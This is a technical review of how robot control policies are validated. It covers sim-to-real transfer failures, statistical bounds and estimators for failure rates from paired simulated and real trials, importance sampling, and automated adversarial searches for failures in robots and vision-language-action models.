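Developers usually solve transfer problems before they publish, and their papers then mention the problems only briefly. *AGILE* (2026), which presents a workflow for training humanoids, states that the main failures during development came from motor modeling, contact and motions too aggressive for real motors. It says that randomization and limits on the policy's motions fixed them, but it doesn't count the failures, and it judges the final transfer from demonstrations. *UniBYD* (2025) reports that its policies for robot hands succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation and 62% on average on the real robot. It rules out one possible cause, a training aid that the researchers remove before training ends, but doesn't identify the actual cause.

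A successful demonstration may also test less than the simulation did. In *Into My Arms* (2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues describe a humanoid that lifted a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed into a wheelchair without human help. In simulation, their policy reacted to the mannequin's movements and coped with random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons. On the real robot, they replayed motions the policy had produced in simulation. The replay shows the robot can perform the lift, but not how the policy would respond if a person slipped or had a spasm.

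Failure reports also rarely include policies that the simulator wrongly rejected, because teams normally put a policy on a robot only if it did well in simulation. *SO-101 Bench* avoids some of this bias by running the same episodes in both settings. The policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only in reality in 10. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound, which fits its own averages but isn't a general rule. In the SimFoundry experiments, π0 stacked dishes far more reliably on the robot than in simulation.

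The largest gap in these reports is that they lack the total number of policies tried, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Digit "consistently" fell, but nobody knows how many humanoid policies walk backward without trouble after the same kind of training. Counting published failures by cause would show what researchers study and choose to report, which may differ a lot from what goes wrong most often.

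The cases here also come from research laboratories, where people watch the robot, reset the scene after each trial and stop when something looks wrong. A factory robot may run for months with worn parts and unfamiliar objects. An industrial accident could be better evidence about such conditions, but only if someone recorded the simulation's predictions beforehand. Without that record, an investigator cannot tell whether the simulation was wrong, the situation was never simulated, or the company changed the robot after testing it.

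*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compares three policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each combination. One policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. But across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and real rates of safety violations was only 0.09, compared with 0.91 for task success. With only 12 data points, the margin around the safety correlation is wide, roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so the true relationship could be moderate or even negative. A team that had seen the policy knock the object over in simulation would have been right to expect it on the robot, but would have had little basis for predicting how often.

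## Statistical estimates of failure rates from simulated and real trials

The most direct way to learn how often a robot fails is to run it many times and count. Suppose a policy fails at a true rate p and its trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 20 clean trials that is only about 15%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If one trial fails, it takes about 47,000. And 1 in 10,000 is not especially rare, because a robot that attempts a two-minute task around the clock would still fail about once a fortnight.

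Most studies run too few real trials to estimate even a rough success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 40. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), batches of 20 real trials of π0.5 on a grasping task gave success rates from 55% to 75%, while a larger set of real trials put the rate at 65%.

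### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that corrects many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. Here the predictions come from a simulator. Let Y be the policy's real score in some situation and f its score in a simulated copy of that situation. The average real score always equals

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

Simulation can estimate the first term cheaply. The second term is the simulator's average error, and paired trials can estimate it. With N simulated trials and n pairs, the estimate is

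(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials, in 80 of the 100 matching simulated trials, and in 78% of a very large number of further simulated trials. The estimated real success rate is 0.78 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.68. In the paired trials, the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 points. Compared with the larger simulated run, the paired situations were slightly easier than average, so the estimate is slightly below the 70% observed in the real trials.

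The second term removes any simulator error that is the same in every situation, but an error that changes from one situation to the next adds variance. If N is large enough to make the first term nearly exact, the estimate's variance is Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for real trials alone. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

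The same totals of 70 and 80 successes can come from a useful simulator or a useless one:

| Outcome of the 100 pairs | Simulator predicts most failures | Simulator unrelated to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 68 | 56 |
| Only the simulated trial succeeds | 12 | 24 |
| Only the real trial succeeds | 2 | 14 |
| Both fail | 18 | 6 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Margin of error (95%) | 7 points | 12 points |

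The real outcomes alone have a variance of 0.21 and give a margin of error of 9 percentage points. A team would get a worse estimate by using the unrelated simulator than by ignoring it.

### How many real trials SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues built a version of this method for robot arms, called SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to generate a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A Franka arm then tried to pick up each object and put it in the right place, with partial credit for completing part of the task. A single simulated run is a noisy prediction of a single real one, so they repeated each simulation with the object in many slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores.

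They tested two policies. One was a small policy trained on 200 demonstrations of moving a tomato to a plate. The other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 pairs:

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
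| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 further simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed roughly 80 objects instead of 60 to reach that width. More simulation can't narrow the interval indefinitely, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely the simulator's error can be estimated. For π0, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 simulated trials.

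The last row of the table matters most for validation. π0 scored 98% on the three remaining starting positions, which were the easy ones. With so few failures, the real scores hardly varied, and the simulator could not predict the variation that was left. Simulation seems to save the most real trials for policies that fail too often to be deployed.

SureSim's guarantee requires the paired situations and the extra simulated ones to come from the same distribution. The experiment only approximated this, because the extra objects came from a public library of 3D models, since no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. On average, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation on the copied objects and 0.77 on the library objects. That shift alone moves the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78, and the confidence interval doesn't account for it.

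Xu and colleagues report a much larger benefit from the same kind of correction. Across three batches of 20 pairs, it cut the standard deviation of π0.5's estimated success rate from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points. But real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes. By the formula above, corrected estimates from 20 pairs should have a standard deviation of about 12 points, slightly more than estimates from real trials alone, so the three corrected estimates were probably close together by chance.

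### Control variates

Prediction-powered inference, in the form above, takes simulated scores at face value. The older technique of *control variates* first multiplies them by a factor β, so that a poor simulator gets less weight. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out the best β for n pairs and k further simulated trials. With it, the variance of the estimate becomes

(1/n) · [1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)] · Var(Y)

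where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. If ρ is zero, the best β is also zero and the result is the same as for real trials alone. If k is very large, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a quarter and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 81%.

Two tests on real machines gave very different results. In the first, the simulator rebuilt scenes that an autonomous car had recorded on the road. At intersections, the real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 pairs of real and simulated results gave the same precision as 807 real recordings. The correlation is probably so high because the distance depends largely on where the other vehicles were, which the recording fixes. In the second test, a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation was 0.07, and 200 pairs with 400 extra simulated trials reduced the variance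 by only 0.3%.

The researchers then trained a small network to predict the robot's real error from its simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6% because training the network used 40 to 50 of the 200 pairs. The paper equates this gain with 38% more real tests, but that figure doesn't account for the pairs used in training. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

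The control-variate confidence intervals are also less reliable than SureSim's because they depend on an estimate of the variance, which can be too low when it comes from only a few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested this by treating one simulator setting as reality, so that they knew the true average. The control-variate intervals tended to miss that average more often as the number of extra simulated trials grew.

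Pairing simulated trials with real ones can be difficult because copying a real scene requires knowing exactly where every object is, which may take a motion-tracking system. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, avoid this by training a network to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene. For a block-stacking arm, they trained it on 5,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, then applied it to 200 photographs of real scenes in which the robot never moved. The average prediction over those photographs replaces the simulated mean, and the real trials correct it. To avoid biasing the correction, they compare each real trial with a prediction from a network that was not trained on that trial. The variance of the estimate fell consistently, but the intervals are approximations for large samples, and 100 real trials with few failures may be too few.

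### Intervals that allow early stopping

These intervals generally assume that the team fixed the number of trials in advance. But people watch the results come in and are tempted to stop when they look good. Stopping this way makes a nominal 95% interval miss the true failure rate more than 5% of the time.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe an *anytime-valid* method, which stays correct however often the team looks. It works like a series of bets against every possible success rate m:

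1. Start with a wealth of 1 for each m.
2. Before each real trial, choose a stake λ for each m.
3. After the trial, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(y − m), where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Rule out every m whose wealth has ever reached 20.

If m is the true rate, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The values of m for which the wealth has stayed below 20 therefore form a 95% confidence interval.

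Simulators only help to choose the stakes. If a simulator predicts an average score s with variance v, the recommended stake is

λ = (s − m) / [v + (s − m)²]

When m = 0.5, a simulator that predicts 95% success leads to a stake of 1.8. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and five in a row rule out 0.5. A simulator that predicts 75% leads to a stake of 1, and ruling out 0.5 takes eight successes in a row. The larger stake loses more on a failure, cutting the wealth to a tenth instead of a half. A bad simulator therefore makes the interval wider but not invalid. The full method uses many simulators at once and shifts weight toward those whose predictions fit the real results so far.

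The proof assumes that the real trials are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the score has known limits, and that the team sets each stake before it sees the result. It does not require pairing, and it holds even if the stakes use no simulator. Chen and Weng (2026) also set it out in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*. An earlier method from the same group, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), used the bets to weight the real results and gave a single estimate without an interval. That estimate improves on the plain average only if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce.

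Chen and Weng report intervals 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32% with 30 or fewer trials and 10% with ten or fewer. SureSim is not among the nine because it could run on only one of the tasks. Most of the "simulators" were invented probability distributions that didn't model a robot, so the results are good evidence for the betting method but don't show how much a physics engine adds. The best evidence on that comes from a task in which a humanoid followed joystick commands. Three MuJoCo models did about as well there as far larger sets of invented distributions, and they narrowed the interval faster at the start.

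### Why simulation cannot certify rare failures

Suppose a team runs 60 pairs and the policy succeeds every time, in both worlds. This looks like a perfect simulator. But the 3/n rule applies to disagreements as well as failures, so real and simulated outcomes may still differ in up to about 5% of situations. The real failure rate satisfies

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated success)

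A robot's real failure rate is at most its failure rate in simulation plus the rate at which simulated and real trials disagree. Ten million simulated trials without a failure would make the first term negligible, but the second could still be 5%. To show that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 pairs of simulated and real trials with no disagreement. Those pairs would include 30,000 real trials without a failure, which would be enough to establish the bound without a simulator.

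Large-sample formulas can understate the uncertainty in a failure rate estimated from paired simulated and real trials. They calculate uncertainty from how much the differences between simulated and real outcomes vary, and if all 60 pairs agree, the differences don't vary at all. With ten million failure-free simulated trials added, the formulas would give a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero. An interval that is valid for small samples avoids this mistake, but it is wide.

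Measuring a distance or a force rather than just success or failure gives more information per trial. But the methods here estimate averages, which Luo and colleagues name as a limitation of *Sim2Val*. A robot arm that keeps an average of 30 cm from a person may still touch them once in every thousand passes. Agreement between simulated and real results on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence about such rare events. In MANIGUARD, for example, the simulated runs predicted task success far better than they predicted safety violations.

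One way around the limit is to assume a maximum gap between simulation and reality and add it to the simulated failure rate. Chen and Weng describe an existing method of this kind and point out that its guarantee holds only if the assumed gap is right. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the assumed gap has to be smaller than 1 in 10,000, and no practical number of real trials can check that. The assumption would have to rest on something other than trial counts, such as a physical limit on the robot's force.

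### Importance sampling

A simulator can still estimate rare failures within its own model, and *importance sampling* makes this much cheaper. Testers deliberately run dangerous situations more often than they occur, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If situation s has probability P(s) in service and testers choose it with probability q(s), the estimated failure rate over N trials is

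(1/N) Σ [P(s_i)/q(s_i)] · 1[trial i fails]

The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly right if the probabilities are correct and q is above zero wherever a failure could occur.

Suppose a robot pushes boxes across a table, oil has spilled on the table in 1 of every 1,000 pushes, and the box falls off in a tenth of those pushes and never otherwise. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a thousand ordinary trials would probably show no failure. If testers instead put oil on the table in half of 1,000 trials, they will see about 50 failures. They then weight each failure by the usual frequency of oil divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

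The estimated failure rate depends on the assumed frequency of oil spills. If oil is actually present in 1 of every 100 pushes, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. In a simulator, the estimate also depends on how the physics engine models a box on oil. Running more trials would not reveal an error in the assumed frequency or in the model.

Testers can remove the second dependence by running the chosen situations on the real robot. Mahboob and colleagues note that importance sampling in robotics usually works this way, with the simulator used only to choose where to test. A poor choice then wastes trials but doesn't bias the result. However, the rare-event limit still applies. Of the 1,000 real trials, 500 had no oil. If none of those failed, the failure rate on a dry table could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate. A bound near 1 in 10,000 would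 require assuming that dry tables are safe.

In an early application to self-driving cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) estimated the probability of an accident on a simulated highway, given an assumed model of normal traffic. Importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated Unitree Go2 walking over bumps and hollows. Its original policy failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so uniform sampling needs about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure. They trained a network to score 10,000 combinations of position, width and height for risk, then sampled the riskier ones more often. The original policy failed at least 681 times in about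 120,000 runs, compared with about 43 expected under uniform sampling. The failure count is then scaled down to correct for the oversampling.

The corrected figure is a failure rate over that grid of bumps, with every combination treated as equally likely. Nobody measured how often a working robot meets each combination. The researchers caution that a pool of test situations may not match deployment conditions.

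The study also included 50 weighted trials on a real arm. The weights were so uneven that the trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones, a figure known as the effective sample size. A few heavily weighted outcomes can dominate such an estimate, so a report should give the effective sample size next to the failure rate.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees for a finite number of samples, but these account only for random sampling error. The paper contrasts this kind of estimate with automated searches for failures, which usually cover only part of the failure space.

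### When the work differs from the tests

Like a success rate under domain randomization, each of these estimates applies only to the mixture of situations in which it was measured. Suppose a policy succeeds with 95% of familiar objects and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of the test objects are unfamiliar, its success rate in the test is 91.5%. In a warehouse where 40% are unfamiliar, it is 81%. A narrow confidence interval around the test figure would exclude the warehouse figure, even though both are correct. If the test reported separate success rates for familiar and unfamiliar objects, the warehouse's operator could calculate the rate to expect there, provided that the operator knows the warehouse's mixture and nothing else has changed.

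Test data seldom match service conditions unless the team plans for it. Luo and colleagues observe that teams tend to collect interesting or safety-critical situations, whereas the formulas in *Sim2Val* assume a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. Importance weights can correct for this mismatch if the team recorded how it chose the situations.

Trials can also be less independent than they look. If 30,000 trials without a failure all use one robot on one table, they provide little evidence about a fault that affects one gripper in a hundred, because the relevant sample size for that fault is the number of grippers tested.

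Data from elsewhere can still improve an estimate without being included in it. In the *X4Val* study, Luo and colleagues trained a driving policy on American roads and estimated its average error on German ones. Using the American results to help train the network that predicts errors reduced the variance by 15 to 20%, although the estimate itself used only German scenes. Pooling the two countries' results would have narrowed the interval further, but the resulting average would not have described either country.

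Changing the policy raises the same problem, because trials of the old version did not test the robot now in service. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero. In another driving test, Luo and colleagues used results from five earlier versions of a policy to help evaluate the sixth. The old results again only trained the predictor, and 200 trials of the new version were used to correct its predictions. The variance fell by 38%, so the 200 trials gave an estimate as precise as about 325 would have given alone. The test used a detailed simulation in place of real roads, so the saving could be smaller with physical vehicles.

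## Automated searches for failures and measures of scenario coverage

To estimate a failure rate, testers have to choose situations with known probabilities, but testers who only want to find failures can choose any situations, including the worst they can think of. They can also have a program choose. *Falsification* is an automated search for a situation in which a system breaks a stated requirement.

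The search needs a *scenario*, a situation described by parameters that the program can change. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of abstraction that developers of self-driving cars use: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical one gives each parameter a range, and a concrete one fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

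### Grids, pairs and behavior

*Scenario coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations that a test suite has exercised. The simplest set is a grid. Suppose testers choose five levels for each of ten factors in a robot arm's task, such as the object's weight, its position and the lighting. The grid has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At a minute each, one simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all.

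*Combinatorial testing* usually asks only that every pair of levels occur together in at least one test. Any two factors have 25 combinations of levels, and each test covers one of them, so the suite needs at least 25 tests. Each test covers a combination for all 45 pairs of factors at once, which is why the number stays so small. (Exactly 25 tests can work for up to six factors, so ten factors need somewhat more.)

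Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. For example, a gripper might drop a box only if the box is heavy, slippery and off-center. Three factors with five levels each have 125 combinations, so 25 pairwise tests include at most a fifth of them. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, and even those leave out values between the levels and any factor that nobody listed.

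Behavior-based coverage measures what happened during the tests rather than the conditions the testers set. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) divides a table into small regions and reports the share that the target object visited. It also calculates this share for failed tests alone, which shows how varied the failures are.

### A complete grid that missed failures

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, compared random, grid and genetic testing on a simulated eye-surgery robot that withdraws a needle through a small entry port. The researchers described each starting position by two angles and a depth, and divided the possible positions into 5,075 cells. A test fails if the needle tip enters forbidden tissue. The researchers sorted the failures into seven patterns, such as the tip going straight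 from the inside of the eye into the tissue, or leaving through the port and then hitting the eye from outside.

| Method | Tests | Cells covered | Tests that failed | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 runs of 4,603 | 52% per run | 3.4% | 6 |
| Grid | 5,075 | 100% | 9.0% | 3 |
| Genetic | 4 runs of 4,603 | 12% per run | 89.5% | 7 |

The grid search had a test in every cell but still missed four patterns, because starting positions in the same cell can lead to different failures. Its smaller number of tests may explain part of the shortfall. At the rates seen in random testing, 5,075 tests would produce only about three examples of the missed patterns. The genetic search also had an advantage because the researchers seeded it with risky regions they knew from earlier tests.

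The same controller in the same simulator thus has three failure rates, depending on how the tests were chosen. The researchers used 4,603 tests per run because that many random tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This bound does not apply to the other two methods.

The choice of parameters also affected what the tests found. When Jiang and colleagues drew random needle-tip positions using x, y and z coordinates instead of angles and depth, the robot could reach fewer than 5% of them. Tests from the usable positions produced 943 failures, compared with 624 from angles and depth, but all 943 followed the same pattern.

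Concentrating tests on failures can help engineers check a repair. An older version of the controller had a fault that appeared only when two motors were near their limits. Random tests failed about equally often with the faulty and repaired versions (3.3% and 3.4%). The genetic search ran 13 to 14 times as many tests near those limits, and its tests failed 91.3% of the time with the faulty version and 89.5% with the repaired one. This difference is small, but variation between runs would not explain it. The researchers have not repeated these tests on a physical robot.

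### Falsification step by step

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took a self-driving car through the whole process, from a simulated copy of a test track to the track itself:

1. They described the scenario. The car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The parameters are the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds).
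2. They stated a requirement. The center of the car must always stay more than 2.5 m from the center of the pedestrian.
3. They turned the requirement into a signed margin, ρ = min_t d(t) − 2.5, where d(t) is the distance in meters at time t. A negative margin means that the car broke the requirement.
4. They searched for scenarios with a negative margin. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% had one.
5. They chose seven scenarios, some with negative margins and some with positive ones, and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

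In step 4, the program drew scenarios at random. Other searches use the margin to choose what to try next. A scenario with a margin of 0.3 m is closer to failure than one with a margin of 3 m, but a pass-or-fail result records both as passes.

Engineers often write more complicated requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a notation that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Each requirement has a margin, called robustness. For "always" it is the smallest margin over time, for "eventually" the largest, and for two requirements joined by "and" the smaller of the two. Engineers have to scale margins in different units to make them comparable. Otherwise, when combining margins of 0.2 m and 5 newtons, the search would focus on the 0.2 m margin simply because its number is smaller.

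The margin also has to reflect the relevant harm. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its center, and its side is 0.95 m from the center. A pedestrian 2.4 m from the center could therefore be 0.3 m from the front bumper or 1.45 m from the side, but the margin would be the same in both cases.

### How the search methods differ

Random search ignores earlier results, so it is slow when failures are rare. But it is simple and gives a baseline for judging other methods.

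**Evolutionary search** starts with a group of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest margins, changes them slightly and repeats. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the shapes of objects. The search moves a few points on an object's surface, bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit, and simulates the policy on the new shape. Across 22 household objects, it cut a grasping policy's success rate by 76% on average. Random changes to the same kinds of points cut it by 65%, so most of the drop did not depend on the evolutionary search.

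**Bayesian search** fits a statistical model to past tests to predict an untried scenario's margin and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests a scenario where the predicted margin is low or very uncertain. This suits slow simulations with few parameters. Kanwal and colleagues used a related but simpler method to test VLAs on picking up objects. Their program generates a batch of random scenes, sorts them by how much they differ from earlier tests, and runs the first one that a small classifier predicts will fail. In ten runs of 200 tests each, GR00T N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes, 36.5% of scenes chosen only for their difference from earlier tests, and 65.3% of scenes chosen with the classifier. The object's positions covered about 86% of the table's regions in all three cases, so position coverage alone would not have distinguished the methods.

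**Reinforcement-learning search** trains a second policy, called an adversary, to make the robot's control policy fail. The adversary acts at every time step, so it can find harmful sequences of events. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to push a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. Four standard push tests produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary toppled the robot every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple it with joysticks, and three succeeded.

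The results for the pushed robot are compatible. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate under those random pushes below about 0.3%. The adversary can still make the robot fall with a sequence of equally weak pushes, but this does not measure how often such a sequence occurs.

These searches covered different robots and tasks, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. They suggest that guided search helps most when failures are rare and depend on timing, and helps little when random changes already cause many failures. A search can also map the border between success and failure instead of collecting failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes more than 40,000 simulated experiments on four robots that focused sampling on this border, and fits an equation to it.

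### An industrial trial with a walking inspection robot

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) tested navigation software at ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robot. They started from five obstacle layouts, including a narrow corridor and a pair of boxes. An evolutionary search moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to minimize the robot's distance from them.

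For one experimental system, the search generated 429 tests. The robot reached its goal in 40.3% of them. In another 42.2%, its protective software predicted a collision and stopped it, which counts as a failed mission but not as a collision. The remaining tests timed out. The system had the most trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m, where it either drove too close to an obstacle or would not go through.

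A second system succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, with 7.7% safety stops. That comparison was biased toward the second system because the search had selected tests that were hard for the first. The researchers therefore ran a new search against the second system, which succeeded in 68.3% of the resulting 422 tests. Its advantage persisted, so it was probably real, at least in simulation.

ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on five of its own navigation systems. The results are confidential, but all eight engineers who answered a survey rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Half had no concerns about the sim-to-real gap and half had only marginal ones, although some mentioned sensor noise, moving obstacles and unrealistically simple shapes. One engineer would not release a navigation system without these tests, and another would still retest on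 the real robot.

The survey is good evidence that engineers found the tool useful, but weaker evidence that the simulated failures would also happen on a physical robot. Only three of the eight respondents had used the tool hands-on, and the paper doesn't report what share of the failures recurred on a robot.

### Stress tests for vision-language-action models

Falsification needs a stated requirement, but a VLA can receive an endless variety of instructions, so writing a success test for each is impractical. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, 2026) instead compares pairs of runs. If a change to the scene or wording should not affect the robot's path, a large change in the path is suspicious, even if nobody has defined success for that instruction. This method found several kinds of failure in five VLAs, including some in runs where the robot completed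 its task. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) combines the idea with evolutionary search, which found more errors than random search in models that interpret underwater images.

A high failure rate in generated tests can result from a weak policy as well as a good search. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports that 1,108 of its 1,200 generated tests (92%) made a vision-language-action (VLA) model fail. For OpenVLA, one of the three models tested, the rate was 90%. But in experiments by Kanwal and colleagues, OpenVLA failed in 95% of random scenes. The scenes differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show why a search needs to be compared with random testing.

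Most of these tests fix the scene before the robot moves, but *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes it partway through. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair use the same actions until the gripper approaches the object. The benchmark then changes the scene in one of them, for example by moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle.

Success rates for all 14 policies fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. These drops understate the disruption because they are partly offset by a few runs that succeeded only after the change. The best policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, losing 1,336 earlier successes and gaining 264 new ones. Depending on the policy, 20.8% to 56.1% of previously successful runs failed after the change.

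Moving the target or its destination reduced performance the most, along with camera and sensor changes. Many policies issue several actions at a time, so they may keep reaching for the old position until they process a new image. Zhang and colleagues tried shortening the interval between images, but no setting they tested closed the gap. A pairwise test suite that included camera angle and object position would miss this weakness if it set both only at the start.

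### Found failures replayed on hardware

A search for low margins favors scenarios in which simulator errors hurt the policy, just as training favors errors that help it. The can that flew out of the basket in RoboTwin, for example, would have counted as a failure found by the search. Testers therefore need to know what share of the failures found in simulation also occur on hardware, but few studies report it.

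In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, the car broke the distance requirement in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) of two scenarios that had failed in simulation. In one of them it hit the dummy. It met the requirement in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) of five scenarios that had passed. With only eight runs, the true rate at which simulated failures recur on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 92%, and two scenarios are weak evidence about the other failures the search found. Still, the scenarios that failed in simulation were clearly better places to look for real failures than those that passed.

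One of the scenarios that passed in simulation went badly on the track. The car kept 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track, so a wide margin in simulation may not hold in a real test. The track runs also varied a lot from one to the next, partly because a person had to trigger the pedestrian dummy by hand.

Goel and colleagues printed four of their altered objects in plastic and tried them on real arms:

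| Object | Real success, original shape | Real success, altered shape | Simulated success, altered shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | not given |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | not given |

All four shapes made the real robot fail much more often. With 40 trials per plug result and 20 per grasping result, the drops are too large to be chance. Further training in simulation on each altered plug raised real-world success on that plug, to 90% for one and 82.5% for the other, but another search might find new weaknesses.

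Shi and colleagues replayed an attack on a stronger ANYmal controller, which the winning team had used in an underground robotics competition. The attack combined speed commands with false readings of the robot's tilt. With tilt errors of up to 3°, both the simulated and the real robot lost their balance, and the researchers stopped the real one before it hit the ground. With errors limited to 2°, neither lost its balance. The real sensors' errors reach almost 3° on a flat floor, so errors of the size used in the attack are realistic, although the harmful sequence may be rare.

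A simulated failure that is reproduced on a track is strong evidence that the robot has a weakness, even if the simulator has other faults. It does not show that the failure had the same cause in simulation as on the track. When the car hit the dummy, its software had failed to detect it for at least a second. In other runs, the software kept switching between giving way and going first. Fremont and colleagues worked out these causes from the track recordings, and a developer relying on the simulation alone might have repaired something else.

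### When a search finds nothing

Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification gives no guarantee when it fails to find a counterexample. It also does not give a failure rate, because a guided search does not sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in service. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write that the open questions for self-driving cars include when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk.

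A search can find no failures because it left out a factor. Shi and colleagues trained adversaries that could use only speed commands, only false tilt readings or only pushes to the feet. None of them toppled the stronger controller, so these three searches alone would have suggested that the robot was robust. Adversaries that could use any two of the three methods did topple it.

The search may also have the wrong goal. In the same study, an adversary trained to minimize the walking policy's reward made the robot walk badly but not fall. At ANYbotics, field tests of the released navigation system revealed two new types of failure, and the engineers then asked for simulated searches aimed at those failures.

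Running a search on a version of the software with a known fault shows whether the search can find that kind of fault. If it can, finding nothing in another version is somewhat more informative about similar faults. In the needle experiment, the overall failure rate from random testing would not have revealed the motor-limit fault, even after more than 18,000 tests.

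## Simulated workers and bystanders

The automated searches described so far mostly varied objects, obstacles and pushes. For a robot that works near people, testers also have to vary the person. People are harder to simulate than objects because they choose what to do, make mistakes and react to the robot.

According to the University of York's *Using simulation*, guidance on testing robots that share a workspace with people, a model needs enough detail to answer the safety question at hand. For a test of whether a robot could hurt someone, these features of a person can matter:

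- body shape and arm length, which determine whether a hand can get past a fence
- speed, which determines whether someone can reach the robot before it stops
- the order of tasks, which puts the person in certain places at certain times
- attention to the robot
- errors, such as skipping a step
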